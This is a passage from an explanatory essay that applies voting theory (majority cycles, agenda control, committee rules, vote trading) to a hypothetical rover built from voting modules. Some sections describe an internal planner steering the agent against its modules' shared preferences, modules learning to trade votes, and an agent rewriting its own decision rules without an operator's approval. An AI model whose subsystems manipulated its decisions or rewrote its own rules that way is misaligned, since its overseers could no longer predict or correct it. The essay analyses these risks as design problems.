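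Fiorina and Plott compared the results with predictions from economics, sociology, political science and game theory. When an unbeaten point existed, it was consistently the best predictor of where committees ended up. Even without one, the outcomes clustered instead of scattering across the grid.

These committees each made one decision, whereas an agent's subsystems may face the same choice repeatedly. *Committee Decisions under Majority Rule Revisited* (2016) reran two of the original arrangements with committees that made repeated decisions while their preferences stayed fixed. The outcomes drifted away from the unbeaten point over time, but decisions were still no less stable when there was no unbeaten point. The laboratory evidence therefore supports the idea that majority decisions stay reasonably orderly, but it gives less reason to expect them to settle exactly where the theory predicts.

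People may also have stopped at a central point because it seemed fair or because they wanted to leave. A software committee would need an explicit rule for when to stop.

### How often do real votes cycle?

The political scientist William Riker took the instability theorems as a serious challenge to democracy. In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), he argued that we can't infer what the people want from a vote, because majorities may cycle and leaders may manipulate the agenda. He thought elections could still let voters remove officials.

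Tullock argued in 1967 that cycles would be confined to a small area near the centre, where voters would lose patience with trivial differences and adjourn. Tovey's theorem later made this argument rigorous. Grofman broadly agreed with Tullock. He thought calculations that treat every ranking as equally likely greatly overstate how often cycles occur, because even a modest tendency for voters to see the options in the same left-to-right order makes cycles rare.

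Grofman's best evidence comes from elections in which voters ranked the candidates, so researchers could work out the result of every two-way contest. He and Scott Feld found that every election in their sample had a candidate who beat all the others. Majority preferences were transitive in two-thirds of the elections. In the rest, no more than 2 per cent of the sets of three candidates formed a cycle.

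Legislative votes are harder to interpret. Once a proposal has lost, it usually doesn't come up again, so a cycle could exist without anyone seeing it. Riker therefore had to infer cycles from what he thought members wanted. Gerry Mackie's *Democracy Defended* (2003) re-examines Riker's historical cases and argues that he misread the evidence in nearly all of them. Mackie's criticism weakens the case that cycles have often decided important votes, but the lack of visible cycles doesn't show that majority preferences were transitive.

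Politics may also be unusually orderly. McMurray (2019), in *Why the Political World is Flat*, reports that a single left–right dimension correctly predicts almost 90 per cent of votes in the US Congress. When disagreements fall mostly along one line, Black's theorem would lead us to expect stability. Parties and shared ideas tie separate political issues together, but a robot's modules may not have anything comparable, particularly if engineers trained each one for a different purpose.

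Researchers still disagree about Tullock's question. In *Existence of majority equilibria with non-ordered preferences*, Crès and Tvede (2025) propose that majority voting can be stable because voters' own preferences aren't neatly ordered.

Grofman does expect cycles in some situations. He imagines a university department that can approve a controversial proposal, reject it, or leave the decision to the dean. One group wants approval but would rather leave the decision to the dean than see the proposal rejected. Another mainly wants to avoid responsibility, but would reject the proposal if the department had to decide. The last group wants rejection, but would rather approve the proposal than give the dean more power. If no group has a majority, then in pairwise votes approval beats leaving it to the dean, leaving it to the dean beats rejection, and rejection beats approval. A rover could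 face the same problem if its modules had to choose between drilling, not drilling, and asking mission control.

### A predictable region without a single goal

An observer who knows the yolk can predict an agent's choice between any two outcomes whose distances from the yolk's centre, c, differ by more than 2r. If r were 0.1, the agent would behave almost exactly as if its goal were to stay close to c, and only choices between outcomes at similar distances from c could reveal a cycle.

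The rover's yolk is too big for this rule to help much with ordinary decisions. Its modules would reliably reject a point 50 units from the centre in favour of one close to it. But no point in the triangle is more than 3.3 units from the centre, and the rule applies only when two points' distances from the centre differ by more than 2.67, so it doesn't settle most choices between compromises the modules might seriously consider. At a coarse enough scale, the rover would seem to want to be near (1.72, 1.81), which is not the ideal point of any of its modules.

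## Who can exploit control over the order and content of choices?

An agenda setter steers a group by repeatedly proposing alternatives to the status quo. Each time, the members vote between the proposal and the status quo, and the winner becomes the status quo for the next vote. The setter doesn't need a vote, because its power comes from deciding what the others vote on.

An agent can have an *inner setter*, an *outer setter*, or both. The inner setter is the subsystem that generates candidate plans, which the other subsystems accept or reject. An outer setter is anyone who arranges the agent's options, such as a user, a competitor, or the outsider who sold the rover a series of swaps.

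Feld and colleagues list what a setter needs to lead voters to any outcome it likes. As in McKelvey's theorem, the voters must consider only the vote at hand and act on even the smallest difference between options, and the setter must be free to propose anything. The setter must also know all the voters' preferences and be allowed to call as many votes as it likes and to put the status quo in the first vote instead of the last.

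A subsystem that sets the agenda is more likely than an outsider to know the other subsystems' preferences. A planning module that trained alongside the rover's other modules could learn from thousands of rejected plans what they will accept. An outsider would have to infer their preferences from the rover's behaviour, and one wrong guess could make a crucial vote fail.

### The same preferences under four procedures

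Suppose the rover has a planner that proposes destinations but has no vote. The rover is at site D, and its subsystems rank four sites as shown below. *Who Controls the Agenda Controls the Legislature* (Ali, Bernheim and colleagues, 2023) uses the same rankings in an example about lawmakers.

| Subsystem | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner (no vote) | A | B | C | D |
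| Caution | D | A | B | C |
| Curiosity | B | C | D | A |
| Speed | C | D | A | B |

Majorities prefer C to D, B to C, and A to B. If the modules are short-sighted, the planner can propose C, then B, then A, and each proposal will pass. The rover ends up at A, even though all three voting modules would rather have stayed at D.

The planner does less well if it must announce the full list of votes in advance and the modules look ahead. Its best list puts B against D, then C against the winner. In the final vote, C would beat D but lose to B, so the first vote is in effect a choice between B and C. Caution and curiosity prefer B, so the rover goes there. No list can take the rover to A, because D covers A, meaning that D beats A and every site A beats, which here is only B.

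Parliaments in the Anglo-American tradition normally vote on the status quo last. Members first settle a proposal's final form, then choose between it and no change. Under this rule the rover can move only to a site that beats D directly, and only C does. Looking ahead makes no difference, since the planner can do no better than offer C in a single vote.

The fourth procedure combines forward-looking modules with a planner that makes its proposals one at a time. Suppose everyone knows there will be three rounds. In the last round, the planner will propose its favourite among the sites that beat the rover's current one. This would move the rover from D to C, from C to B, or from B to A. So with two rounds left, a rover at D would end up at B, and a rover at C would end up at A. When the planner proposes C in the first round, the modules are therefore choosing between ending up at A and ending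 up at B. Caution and speed prefer A, so they vote for C. They then vote for B and finally for A.

Caution and speed would both have preferred to stay at D. But if the rover were still at D in the last round, the planner would propose C, and speed would vote for it. Caution can predict this, so it can't rely on speed to keep the rover at D.

| Procedure | Do the modules look ahead? | Final site |
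|---|---|---|
| Planner reveals proposals one at a time | no | A |
| Planner announces the whole list, with D in the first vote | yes | B |
| The last vote is always against D | either way | C |
| Planner chooses each proposal as it goes, for three rounds | yes | A |

The modules' preferences are the same in every row. Shepsle and Weingast (1981) concluded in *Uncovered Sets and Sophisticated Voting Outcomes with Implications for Agenda Institutions* that majority preferences alone are a poor guide to what an institution will choose. Likewise, an engineer who knew every module's ranking would still need to know how proposals reach a vote to predict the outcome.

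When outcomes are points in a space, a list of options announced in advance to forward-looking voters can move the outcome at most 4r further from the centre of the yolk, where r is the yolk's radius. Feld and colleagues show that this limit falls to 2r if the status quo comes last on the list.

This last rule would have made a large difference to the rover at (1, 1). The curiosity module could get its ideal point, (1, 5), by announcing a list of votes. If the final vote had to be against (1, 1), the module could do no better than a point just short of (2.2, 3.4), about half as far from its ideal as the rover's starting point.

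These limits also depend on the form of the agenda. In *Agendas and the Control of Political Outcomes*, Ordeshook and Schwartz (1987) point out that much of the theory considers only amendment agendas, in which each vote compares the previous winner with a new option, although Congress often uses other kinds. When they included these other kinds, the agenda setter had more influence, even over voters who looked ahead.

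### When foresight fails to protect the voters

Ali and colleagues call a decision *manipulable* if, for every outcome except the setter's favourite, both the setter and a majority prefer some other outcome. They prove that when this condition holds for a finite set of options, forward-looking voters always end up choosing the setter's favourite, provided the number of rounds is at least one less than the number of options. When it fails, the setter can't get its favourite from some starting points, and may do better by committing to a fixed list.

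In one dimension, the condition generally fails, because the setter can't improve on any outcome between the median voter's ideal point and its own. In two dimensions, it fails whenever the setter's ideal point lies outside the region enclosed by the voters' ideal points. In three or more dimensions, it holds for almost every arrangement of ideal points when preferences depend on distance from those points, even if the voters nearly agree with one another and the setter's ideal point is far away. A setter facing a two-dimensional decision can therefore gain by adding a third issue, even one on which the status quo already suits it perfectly.

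The condition also holds when the setter can redistribute something that every voter values. For example, if the planner controls how much computing time each module gets, it could propose taking time from one module and sharing it among the others and itself. Every module except the loser would vote in favour. Ali and colleagues show that under simple majority rule, three rounds of such proposals are enough for the setter to get its favourite outcome.

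To do any of this, the planner only has to keep proposing its favourite among the outcomes a majority prefers to the current one. This strategy leads to the same result whether or not the modules look ahead. A planner could plausibly learn it just by getting a reward whenever the other modules accept a plan it ranks highly.

The setter does need a deadline. Ali and colleagues contrast their result with earlier models in which proposals could continue indefinitely and the setter had much less power. An agent that revises its plan a fixed number of times before acting has such a deadline. Uncertainty may also matter. In *Agenda Control under Policy Uncertainty*, Callander and McCarty (2023) studied bargaining over policies with uncertain effects and found that deals made over a long horizon came to resemble those made in a single round.

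### Why a bad default helps the setter

Even an agenda setter with only one proposal can do well if the status quo is bad enough. *Political Resource Allocation, Controlled Agendas, and the Status Quo* (Romer and Rosenthal, 1978) models officials who propose a budget that voters must either accept or reject. If voters reject it, spending reverts to a level the law has already fixed.

The same model applies if the rover's modules must decide what percentage of the battery to use on the day's drive. The median module's ideal is 50% and the planner's is 100%, and each module prefers whichever amount is closer to its ideal. If the modules reject the planner's proposal, the rover uses a default amount.

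With a default of 20, the median module would be 30 points from its ideal. It will therefore accept anything up to 80, which is also 30 points away, and the planner proposes 80. With a default of 45, the median module won't accept more than 55, so the planner gets only 55. For any default q below 50, the result is 100 − q. (Romer and Rosenthal assume that an indifferent voter says yes. Otherwise the planner would have to offer slightly less.)

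The median module gains nothing from either deal, because each result is as far from its ideal as the default was. If other modules could make proposals too, it could reject 80 and hold out for 50.

A default of 0 would let the planner use the whole battery, because the median module would accept any proposal up to 100. A designer might still choose 0 for safety, since a rover that stays still is unlikely to damage itself. A default of 45 would limit the planner to 55.

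Romer and Rosenthal drew a similar lesson about a 1970s reform proposal that Congress review programmes from a base of zero every few years to cut waste. They warned that this could strengthen the agencies that propose the budgets, since few legislators would let an important programme lose all its money. The theory could be tested in Oregon, where school districts could spend a certain amount without a vote, based on their 1916 spending and growing by 6 per cent a year. The model predicts that, other things being equal, districts with a lower base will spend more.

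The setter can't always succeed by satisfying the median voter. In another of Romer and Rosenthal's examples, a highway department asks three voters to pay to replace an old bridge. The worse the old bridge is, the more the department can spend. If it is bad enough, the voters approve a more expensive project than any of them wanted. The department also needs a different voter's approval depending on the old bridge's condition, so it has to know more than the median voter's ideal budget.

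### Keeping an issue off the agenda

Sometimes the planner does best by proposing nothing. If the default is 70, a majority of modules would prefer 50, but the planner prefers 70 to 50 and can keep it by making no proposal. The same is true of any default from 50 to 100.

Political scientists call the power to decide whether an issue is raised *gatekeeping*. It is weaker than control over the content of proposals. If the other modules could amend whatever the planner put forward, a default of 20 would lead to 50 instead of 80. But the planner could still protect a default of 70 by not raising the issue.

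Shepsle and Weingast (1985) objected that calling congressional committees gatekeepers describes their power without explaining it. The House and the Senate write their own rules, so it is puzzling that a majority would let a committee block changes the majority wants. In a software agent, a module may be a gatekeeper simply because no other module can generate a plan.

### Experiments with agendas

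The economist Charles Plott and his colleague Michael Levine had a practical reason to study agendas. In *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978), they describe belonging to a large flying club that had to choose its fleet of aircraft by majority vote at a single meeting. Earlier discussions had cut the possible fleets from hundreds of thousands to a few hundred, but members still disagreed strongly about these. Plott and Levine had a chance to shape the agenda.

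With that many options, a meeting can't compare them two at a time. It has to vote on broader questions that each eliminate a group of options, and the choice of questions can determine the result. For example, suppose each of the rover's modules votes for whichever pair of the four sites contains its favourite, and a second vote then decides between the two sites in the winning pair.

| First question | Winning pair | Final site |
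|---|---|---|
| A or B, against C or D | C and D | C |
| B or C, against A or D | B and C | B |
| A or C, against B or D | B and D | D |

Plott and Levine designed the club's agenda to lead to the fleet they wanted, and the club chose it. They then ran laboratory experiments in which each participant's payment depended on the group's choice. Groups with the same preferences made different choices under different agendas. They concluded that someone who controls only the agenda can control a group's decision in some circumstances, but that it was not yet known how far those circumstances extend.

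The flying club favoured the agenda setter because it met only once and its many members would have found it hard to predict one another's votes, which they needed to do to look ahead. In smaller groups that vote repeatedly, members can cooperate against the setter. In Fischbacher and Schudy's *Agenda Control and Reciprocity in Sequential Voting Decisions*, committees voted on a known series of proposals, and in some committees a chair controlled the order. Members traded votes in ways that favoured the early proposals, even when the chair had arranged the order for their own benefit. However, members did little to punish chairs who exploited their position, partly because chairs returned favours more often than other members did.

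People may not object to this kind of control. In Plott and Merlob's *Mechanism Design with Public Goods*, a designer steered groups towards an outcome by choosing their subcommittees, chairs and voting rules. The theory predicted the groups' choices accurately, and the participants thought the procedure was fair.

### How a planner can make a divided agent seem to have one goal

With three rounds of proposals, the rover ends up at site A wherever it starts. An observer who placed it at each site in turn would see it go to A every time and stay there, and would naturally infer that A was its goal.

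This happens because the rover moves only when the planner and a majority of the modules both prefer the new site. Each move therefore takes the rover to a site the planner ranks higher, so it can never return to a site it has left. The majority cycle still exists, since a majority prefers D to A, but the planner never proposes going back to D. For the same reason, an outsider couldn't sell the rover a series of swaps that led back to its starting point, as long as every offer went through the planner and it rejected any site it ranked below the current one.

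The observer would be wrong as soon as someone else chose the options. The modules would unanimously choose D if asked to vote directly between A and D. An outsider who could make offers directly to the modules could also exploit the cycle again.

The rover's apparent goal also depends on how long it has to plan. Starting from D, it goes to C if it has time for one round of proposals, to B if it has time for two, and to A if it has time for three. An engineer who gave it a faster processor might think its goals had changed.

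Retraining the voting modules might not help much either. If the rover's options varied in three or more dimensions, its planner could, with enough rounds of voting, still reach its own ideal point after almost any change to the modules' ideal points. Replacing the planner would have a much larger effect, even though it doesn't vote.

Whether the planner has exploited the rover depends on whose ranking counts as the rover's own. The same behaviour, moving from D to A, is a success by the planner's ranking but gives up a better site for a worse one by the ranking on which all the voting modules agree.

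When the planner makes only one proposal, the rover's goals look less consistent. Someone who saw the rover use 55 per cent of its battery one day and 80 per cent another might conclude that its preferences had changed, when only the default had. An outsider who controlled only the default could therefore steer the rover. To raise its battery use from 55 to 80 per cent, the outsider would have to lower the default from 45 to 20.

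## Which divisions of authority make the outcome stable, and what keeps them in place?

Rules about who may propose what can hold an outcome in place, as well as help a planner steer an agent. When the rover is at (1, 1), two of its three modules prefer (1.8, 1.6), and a free vote would take it there. If no module may put (1.8, 1.6) to a vote, the rover stays where it is.

Political scientists call an outcome that is stable for this reason a *structure-induced equilibrium*. Suppose x is the current outcome and W(x) is its win set. For each subsystem i, let Fᵢ(x) be the outcomes that i may propose and Pᵢ(x) the outcomes that i prefers to x. Then x is a structure-induced equilibrium if, for every i,

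W(x) ∩ Fᵢ(x) ∩ Pᵢ(x) = ∅.

In other words, no subsystem is allowed to propose an alternative that it prefers and that would pass. If every subsystem may propose anything, this holds only when the win set W(x) is empty, because any alternative that a majority prefers has at least one supporter who would propose it. Restricting proposals can therefore create stable outcomes without changing the subsystems' preferences. When an agent settles some matters by a method other than majority vote, W(x) is the set of alternatives to x that the method would accept.

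Shepsle set out the idea in 1979 in *Institutional Arrangements and Equilibrium in Multidimensional Voting Models*, which describes three devices that can produce such an equilibrium. A committee system divides the members into smaller groups. A jurisdictional arrangement gives each group its own subject matter. An amendment control rule limits how far the whole body may change a group's proposals. The vocabulary comes from legislatures, but Shepsle wrote that the concepts are "broadly applicable to diverse organizational forms".

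An engineer could build committees, jurisdictions and amendment rules into an agent. A committee would be one or more modules, and its jurisdiction would be the settings it controls. The amendment rule would determine whether other modules can change the committee's plan or only accept or reject it. The engineer could also fix a setting so that no module can propose changing it, or add an arbiter that takes issues one at a time and rejects any proposal that combines them.

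### The same modules under different rules

The modules' ideal points are again (0, 0) for caution, (4, 1) for speed and (1, 5) for curiosity. The first number is the speed setting, and the second is the exploration setting, which is how far the rover strays from mapped ground. The table shows which outcomes are stable under six sets of rules.

| Rule | Stable outcome |
|---|---|
| Any module may propose anything | none |
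| Each proposal may change only one setting | (1, 1) |
| The designer fixes speed at 3, and the modules vote on exploration | (3, 1) |
| The speed module alone sets speed, and caution alone sets exploration | (4, 0) |
| Only curiosity may propose, and nobody may amend | (1, 5) |
| Any module may propose anything, but caution can veto it | (0, 0) |

Someone who watched five rovers, one for each of the last five rules, would probably conclude that their modules wanted different things.

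When only curiosity may propose, every change needs the support of curiosity and one other module. Curiosity and caution can agree on an improvement unless the rover is already on the straight line between their ideal points. The same is true of curiosity and speed. The two lines meet only at curiosity's ideal point, so that point is the only stable outcome. Caution's veto works the same way here. Every change then needs caution and one other module, so only caution's ideal point is stable.

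Exclusive domains give a stable result at (4, 0), where each of the two modules in charge has set its own dial to its preferred value. But all three modules would be closer to their ideal points at (3.8, 0.9). Caution's distance would fall from 4.00 to 3.91, speed's from 1.00 to 0.22, and curiosity's from 5.83 to 4.96. Neither of the two modules in charge can reach that outcome alone. If they agreed to move there together, caution could then get closer to its ideal point by setting exploration back to zero.

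Which subsystem controls which domain also matters. If curiosity, rather than caution, controlled exploration, the stable outcome would be (4, 5), which is further from the ideal points of both caution and speed than (1, 1) is.

### One setting at a time

No proposal that changes only one setting can beat (1, 1), because it is the median on each setting. The rover will also reach (1, 1) from any other starting point. From (−2.2, 0.4), for example, a vote on speed moves the rover to (1, 0.4), and a vote on exploration then moves it to (1, 1). Voting on exploration first would give the same result.

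The proposal to move from (1, 1) to (1.8, 1.6) would win a free vote because speed and curiosity both gain. But if an arbiter splits it into two questions, each half fails.

| Outcome | Caution | Speed | Curiosity | Votes in favour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.00 | 4.00 | (start) |
| (1.8, 1) | 2.06 | 2.20 | 4.08 | speed |
| (1, 1.6) | 1.89 | 3.06 | 3.40 | curiosity |
| (1.8, 1.6) | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.49 | speed, curiosity |

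The numbers are distances from each module's ideal point. Driving faster makes the outcome slightly worse for the curiosity module, and exploring more makes it slightly worse for the speed module, but each module would gain more from the other change than it would lose. The arbiter keeps (1, 1) stable by preventing the modules from trading one change for the other.

Feld and Grofman (1988), in *Majority rule outcomes and the structure of debate*, point out that this method always finds an unbeaten outcome if there is one. If there isn't, members are unlikely to notice that their choice would lose to an alternative that differs in several ways at once. They also prove that, when preferences depend on distance and the dimensions are at right angles, the result lies within √m × r of the yolk's centre, where m is the number of dimensions and r is the yolk's radius. For the rover this limit is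 1.89 units, and (1, 1) is about 1.1 units from the centre.

The limit is looser for an agent with many settings, and with 36 it would be 6r. The uncovered set, which contains the outcomes forward-looking voters can reach under several other procedures, always lies within 4r. Voting on one setting at a time therefore has a tighter limit only when there are fewer than 16 settings.

### When the settings depend on each other

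So far, a module's favourite speed has been the same whatever the exploration setting. In a real robot, it would often depend on that setting. For example, fast driving and rough ground both drain the battery, so a module might favour less of one when there is more of the other.

Suppose each module's dissatisfaction is p² + q² + pq, where p and q are how far speed and exploration exceed the module's ideal levels. If speed is two units too high for a module, its dissatisfaction is lowest when exploration is one unit below its ideal level, even though the ideal levels haven't changed.

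At speed x, the caution, speed and curiosity modules prefer exploration settings of −x/2, 3 − x/2 and 5.5 − x/2 respectively, so a vote picks the middle value, 3 − x/2. At exploration y, they prefer speeds of −y/2, 4.5 − y/2 and 3.5 − y/2, so a vote picks 3.5 − y/2. Both conditions hold only when speed is about 2.67 and exploration is about 1.67. If short-sighted modules keep voting on the two settings in turn, the settings converge to these values.

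The result is different if each setting is voted on only once and the modules look ahead. If the vote on speed comes first, they know that exploration will later be set to 3 − x/2. Substituting this into p² + q² + pq shows that each module does best at its original ideal speed, which is 0 for caution, 4 for speed and 1 for curiosity. The median speed, 1, wins, and exploration is then set to 2.5. If the vote on exploration comes first, the same reasoning leads to a speed of 3 and exploration of 1. Whoever decides the order of the votes can therefore choose between a slow rover that explores and a fast one that explores little.

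De Donder, Le Breton and Peluso (2010) conclude in *Majority Voting in Multidimensional Policy Spaces* that the order of voting makes no difference when voters differ only in their ideal points and share the same link between dimensions. But their argument redefines the dimensions to remove that link. Although the rover's modules meet the condition, the order still matters when they vote on the original two settings.

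When modules link the settings in different ways, more than one outcome can be stable. De Donder and colleagues give an example in which five voters decide one dimension at a time and three outcomes are stable, one of which isn't any voter's ideal point. An agent like this could settle on different outcomes depending on where it started, even with the same parts and rules.

### Pork barrels and vote trading

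Deals across domains can undo a structure-induced equilibrium even when preferences on each issue don't depend on what happens on the others. The standard example is pork-barrel spending, in which every district pays for projects that each benefit only one district.

Suppose three districts, A, B and C, each want a harbour. A harbour is worth 5 to its own district and costs 6, which the three share equally. Each harbour therefore costs more than it is worth. The table shows each district's net gain.

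| Harbours built | A | B | C | What beats it | Votes for the change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 | A's and B's | A, B |
| A's and B's | 1 | 1 | −4 | A's only | A, C |
| A's only | 3 | −2 | −2 | none | B, C |

If the legislature votes on each harbour separately and nobody makes deals, every harbour loses by two votes to one, so building nothing is the stable outcome. Once members can combine harbours in one bill, or trade votes on separate bills, A and B can pass theirs together. But C can then offer to help A cancel B's harbour, which saves both of them money. B and C would then vote to cancel A's harbour too, which brings the legislature back to building nothing and completes a cycle.

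Trading votes can also make everyone worse off. If A votes for B's harbour, B for C's, and C for A's, all three pass and every district loses 1. Similarly, a rover might have three modules, each designed to run its own instrument from a shared battery. Voting on each instrument separately would save the battery, but if the modules trade votes, they may drain it on work that isn't worth the total energy by any module's own criteria.

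The trades depend on members keeping their promises. If A's harbour comes to a vote first and passes with B's help, A has a net gain of 3. Helping B in return would reduce this to 1, so A would do better to break its promise. If B expects this, it won't help in the first place. Members of a legislature can't go to court over broken promises to each other, as businesses can over broken contracts. Writing a bargain into the rules avoids the problem and saves members from renegotiating each time the same question comes up.

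This means separate domains are only as stable as the barriers that stop modules from trading. Modules that can't communicate, can't observe each other's votes and never interact with the same module twice will have difficulty trading. But modules that train together for a long time may learn to trade without any explicit agreement, unless training penalises trading. If subagents can make binding deals, a designer can't rely on broken deals to keep the domains separate.

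### What protects a module's authority

Shepsle and Weingast (1987), in *The Institutional Foundations of Committee Power*, tried to explain why majorities in the US Congress let committees control their own fields despite having ways to bypass them. In the House of Representatives, for instance, 218 members can sign a petition to take a bill away from a committee.

One traditional explanation is that members defer to each other's committees because they want the same treatment in return. Shepsle and Weingast thought this was too vague, since members often have good reasons to break such an understanding. Committees can also punish members who cross them. When Senator James Buckley of New York tried to cut back a large bill of river and harbour projects, the only project the Senate removed was in New York. But such threats work only if a committee regularly handles bills that it can adjust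 member by member.

Their own explanation was that committees get a second chance at the end of the process. To see why this matters, suppose that only the rover's curiosity module may open a question, but the other modules may then offer amendments. The rover is at (1, 1), and curiosity proposes (2.2, 3.3).

| Outcome | Caution | Speed | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1), the status quo | 1.41 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
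| (2.2, 3.3), curiosity's proposal | 3.97 | 2.92 | 2.08 |
| (1.3, 0.3), a hostile amendment | 1.33 | 2.79 | 4.71 |
| (1.8, 1.6), a milder amendment | 2.41 | 2.28 | 3.49 |

Caution offers the hostile amendment, which beats first curiosity's proposal and then the status quo, both times with the votes of caution and speed. Curiosity is now worse off than if it had made no proposal, because its power to open the question did not protect it once the question was open. It could have avoided this by proposing (1.8, 1.6), because no single amendment that beats both that proposal and the status quo would leave curiosity worse off than at (1, 1).

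Now suppose curiosity can reject the final result and restore (1, 1). It would reject the hostile amendment, so passing that amendment would lead back to (1, 1). If the speed module looks ahead, it will vote against the amendment, because it slightly prefers curiosity's proposal to (1, 1). Speed is only taking the veto into account, though an observer might think it was deferring to curiosity's expertise.

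The veto doesn't guarantee that curiosity gets what it proposed. Caution could instead offer the milder amendment, which both caution and speed prefer to curiosity's proposal. Curiosity would accept it because it is still better than the status quo. The veto also fails to protect curiosity's proposal if speed is short-sighted, because caution can then offer the hostile amendment just to provoke the veto and keep the rover at (1, 1).

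In Congress, committees get this second chance when the House and Senate pass different versions of a bill. Negotiators from both chambers, known as conferees, write a compromise, which each chamber must then accept or reject as it stands. If either chamber's conferees refuse to agree, the bill dies. Shepsle and Weingast checked who the conferees were from 1981 to 1983, leaving out a few exceptionally large bills. When they grouped the conferees by year, chamber and type of bill, no category had more than three from outside the committees responsible. This confirms that committees could use such a veto, but not that the threat of a veto explains how members voted earlier. The theory does account for another fact they report, that bills almost never became law after a majority had forced them out of a committee.

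When two committees each have a final veto, an outcome is stable if any change would make at least one of them worse off. Replacing members of either committee can then change policy a great deal, while replacing most of the other members may have no effect. Shepsle and Weingast cite earlier research on the Federal Trade Commission, which changed direction in the 1970s after the membership of its Senate oversight committee changed. Similarly, if two modules in an agent had such vetoes, predicting the agent would require watching those two most closely, since retraining all the others might change nothing.

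### Riker's objection

The argument so far treats the rules as fixed, but people choose rules, and they care about rules because they care about outcomes. *Implications from the Disequilibrium of Majority Rule for the Study of Institutions* (Riker, 1982) called institutions "congealed tastes" and "unstable constants". If a rule leads to an outcome that a majority dislikes, that majority has a reason to change the rule. Choosing rules by majority vote should therefore lead to the same cycles as choosing outcomes directly.

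The rover can run into this problem just by deciding how to divide up its issues. Instead of voting separately on speed x and exploration y, its modules could vote on the total, x + y, and the difference, y − x. The total might represent how ambitious the plan is, and the difference its balance between exploring and travelling. The modules' ideal totals are 0, 5 and 6, and their ideal differences are 0, −3 and 4. The medians are 5 and 0, so the rover ends up at (2.5, 2.5). If the modules vote on 3x + y and 3y − x instead, it ends up at (2.4, 0.8).

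| Issues the modules vote on | Result | Caution | Speed | Curiosity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x, then y | (1, 1) | 1.41 | 3.00 | 4.00 |
| x + y, then y − x | (2.5, 2.5) | 3.54 | 2.12 | 2.92 |
| 3x + y, then 3y − x | (2.4, 0.8) | 2.53 | 1.61 | 4.43 |

In this example, the modules' preferences again depend only on distance. Each division gives a single stable outcome, and the order of the two votes doesn't matter. But if the modules can vote on the division itself, speed and curiosity will replace the first division with the second. Caution and speed will then replace the second with the third, and caution and curiosity will replace the third with the first.

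Feld and Grofman state without proof that with three voters the possible results are cyclic in this way, and they conjecture that this holds for any number of voters. In their example, a university department could discuss job candidates by seniority and method, or by political outlook and the scale of the questions they study. They think some of the haggling over procedure at faculty meetings comes from people sensing that it will affect the result. They advise tolerating the differences, which they consider usually small. But the rover's three results are between 1.4 and 2.1 units apart, which is large for a triangle with sides of four or five units.

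Changing the rules is only one way to escape an unwelcome equilibrium. Fiorina and Shepsle point out that the losers can also invent new options, remove old ones, reframe the issue, move the decision to another body, or leave altogether.

*The Heresthetics of Constitution-Making* (Riker, 1984) describes how the convention that wrote the US Constitution in 1787 debated the method for choosing a president. In July, the delegates voted by seven states to four to have the national legislature choose the president instead of special electors. On 24 August, a delegate from South Carolina proposed that the two houses of the legislature vote jointly, which would help the large states. This also passed by seven to four. When the delegates then compared joint voting with electors, the states split four to four, with two other delegations divided.

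Riker calls this a cycle, although one of its three steps is a tie and the first vote took place a month before the others, when some different delegates were present. His account better supports the claim that new options can reopen a settled question. He thought that legislative election would probably have survived if nobody had proposed the joint vote. Instead, a committee designed the electoral college, which passed by nine states to two. The rule for choosing a president was very unstable while the delegates were debating it, but the one they adopted was still in use, with small changes, when Riker wrote almost two centuries later.

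### Why rules last longer than outcomes

One reason is that changing a rule usually takes more than a simple majority. If all three modules had to agree to a new division of the issues, none of the changes in the rover's cycle would pass. Each of the three divisions would be stable, so the rover would keep whichever it started with. A rule that a simple majority could suspend at any time would not prevent these changes.

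Changing rules also has drawbacks that McKelvey's theorem leaves out. In a legislature, people who try and fail to take power from those in charge may suffer for it. Suppose that each change of division imposes a loss on every one of the rover's modules equivalent to 0.45 units of distance. The first two changes in the cycle would still happen, but curiosity would gain only 0.43 from the third change, so the rover would settle on the third division. If the loss were 0.9, the rover would keep its original division.

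Uncertainty can also help modules agree on a division. If they had to choose one before learning which of the three ideal points each would have, with every assignment equally likely, a module's expected distance from the result would be 2.80 under the first division and about 2.86 under each of the others. Modules trying to minimise that distance would unanimously choose the first. This argument is more convincing for politicians, who may be in the minority after the next election, than for specialised modules, because a caution module will probably still favour caution tomorrow.

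The existing rule may also have an advantage because any new rule must beat it directly. In 1787, for instance, the Articles of Confederation would have remained in force if the delegates' proposed replacement had failed. This limits what can change in one round of reform, but a new rule that wins becomes the status quo for the next round.

None of these replies removes the objection entirely, because a requirement for unanimity is itself a rule that someone had to choose. A rule about changing rules can slow the cycle down, but the explanation must eventually rest on something that members can't change by voting. In *The Rules of the Game*, Shepsle (2016) discusses an alternative view, which he associates with the work of Andrew Schotter and Randall Calvert, that a rule is part of a wider equilibrium of people's behaviour. Each person does best by following the rule as long as the others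 do, so no further rule is needed to keep it in place.

The evidence that rules last is also less clear than it looks. A congressional committee's real jurisdiction can change while the written list of its subjects stays the same, because the written rules are only one source of its authority. King (1994) notes that scholars had taken the rarely changing lists as evidence that jurisdictions rarely changed. Muthoo and Shepsle (2017), in *Rules and Rule Breaking, Institutions and Institutional Change*, add that people break and reinterpret rules as well as revise them.

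### Who sets the rules inside an agent?

Riker's objection is weakest when a designer sets the rules and the modules can't change them. A majority of the rover's modules may oppose the arbiter that splits their proposals, but (1, 1) remains stable if they can't remove it. The designers may disagree about the next version of the software, which could change the rover's behaviour between versions, but not while a single version is running.

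The situation is less clear when an agent acquires its rules through training. Training adjusts the whole system towards a higher score rather than taking a vote among modules, so majority cycles give no reason to expect the rules to cycle. But training can also move authority from one module to another without anyone deciding to do so. For example, engineers might give a caution module control over exploration, but a curiosity module might then learn to supply the maps that the caution module relies on. The engineers' documentation would then be out of date, like the written lists of committee jurisdictions. If modules can influence what the agent trains on, they can also compete indirectly over the rules.

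The objection applies fully to an agent that uses its decision procedure to approve rewrites of that same procedure. Most of what protects human institutions would also be weaker in such an agent, because editing a configuration file is easy, a module faces no punishment for proposing an unsuccessful change, and specialised modules can predict which rules will favour them. A designer who wanted the agent to stay at (1, 1) would have to make the rules harder to change than the settings they govern, for example by requiring every module's consent or an outside operator's approval. Otherwise the rover could cycle through the three divisions of authority as easily as it once cycled through its three routes.

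## What happens when each subsystem can block a change?

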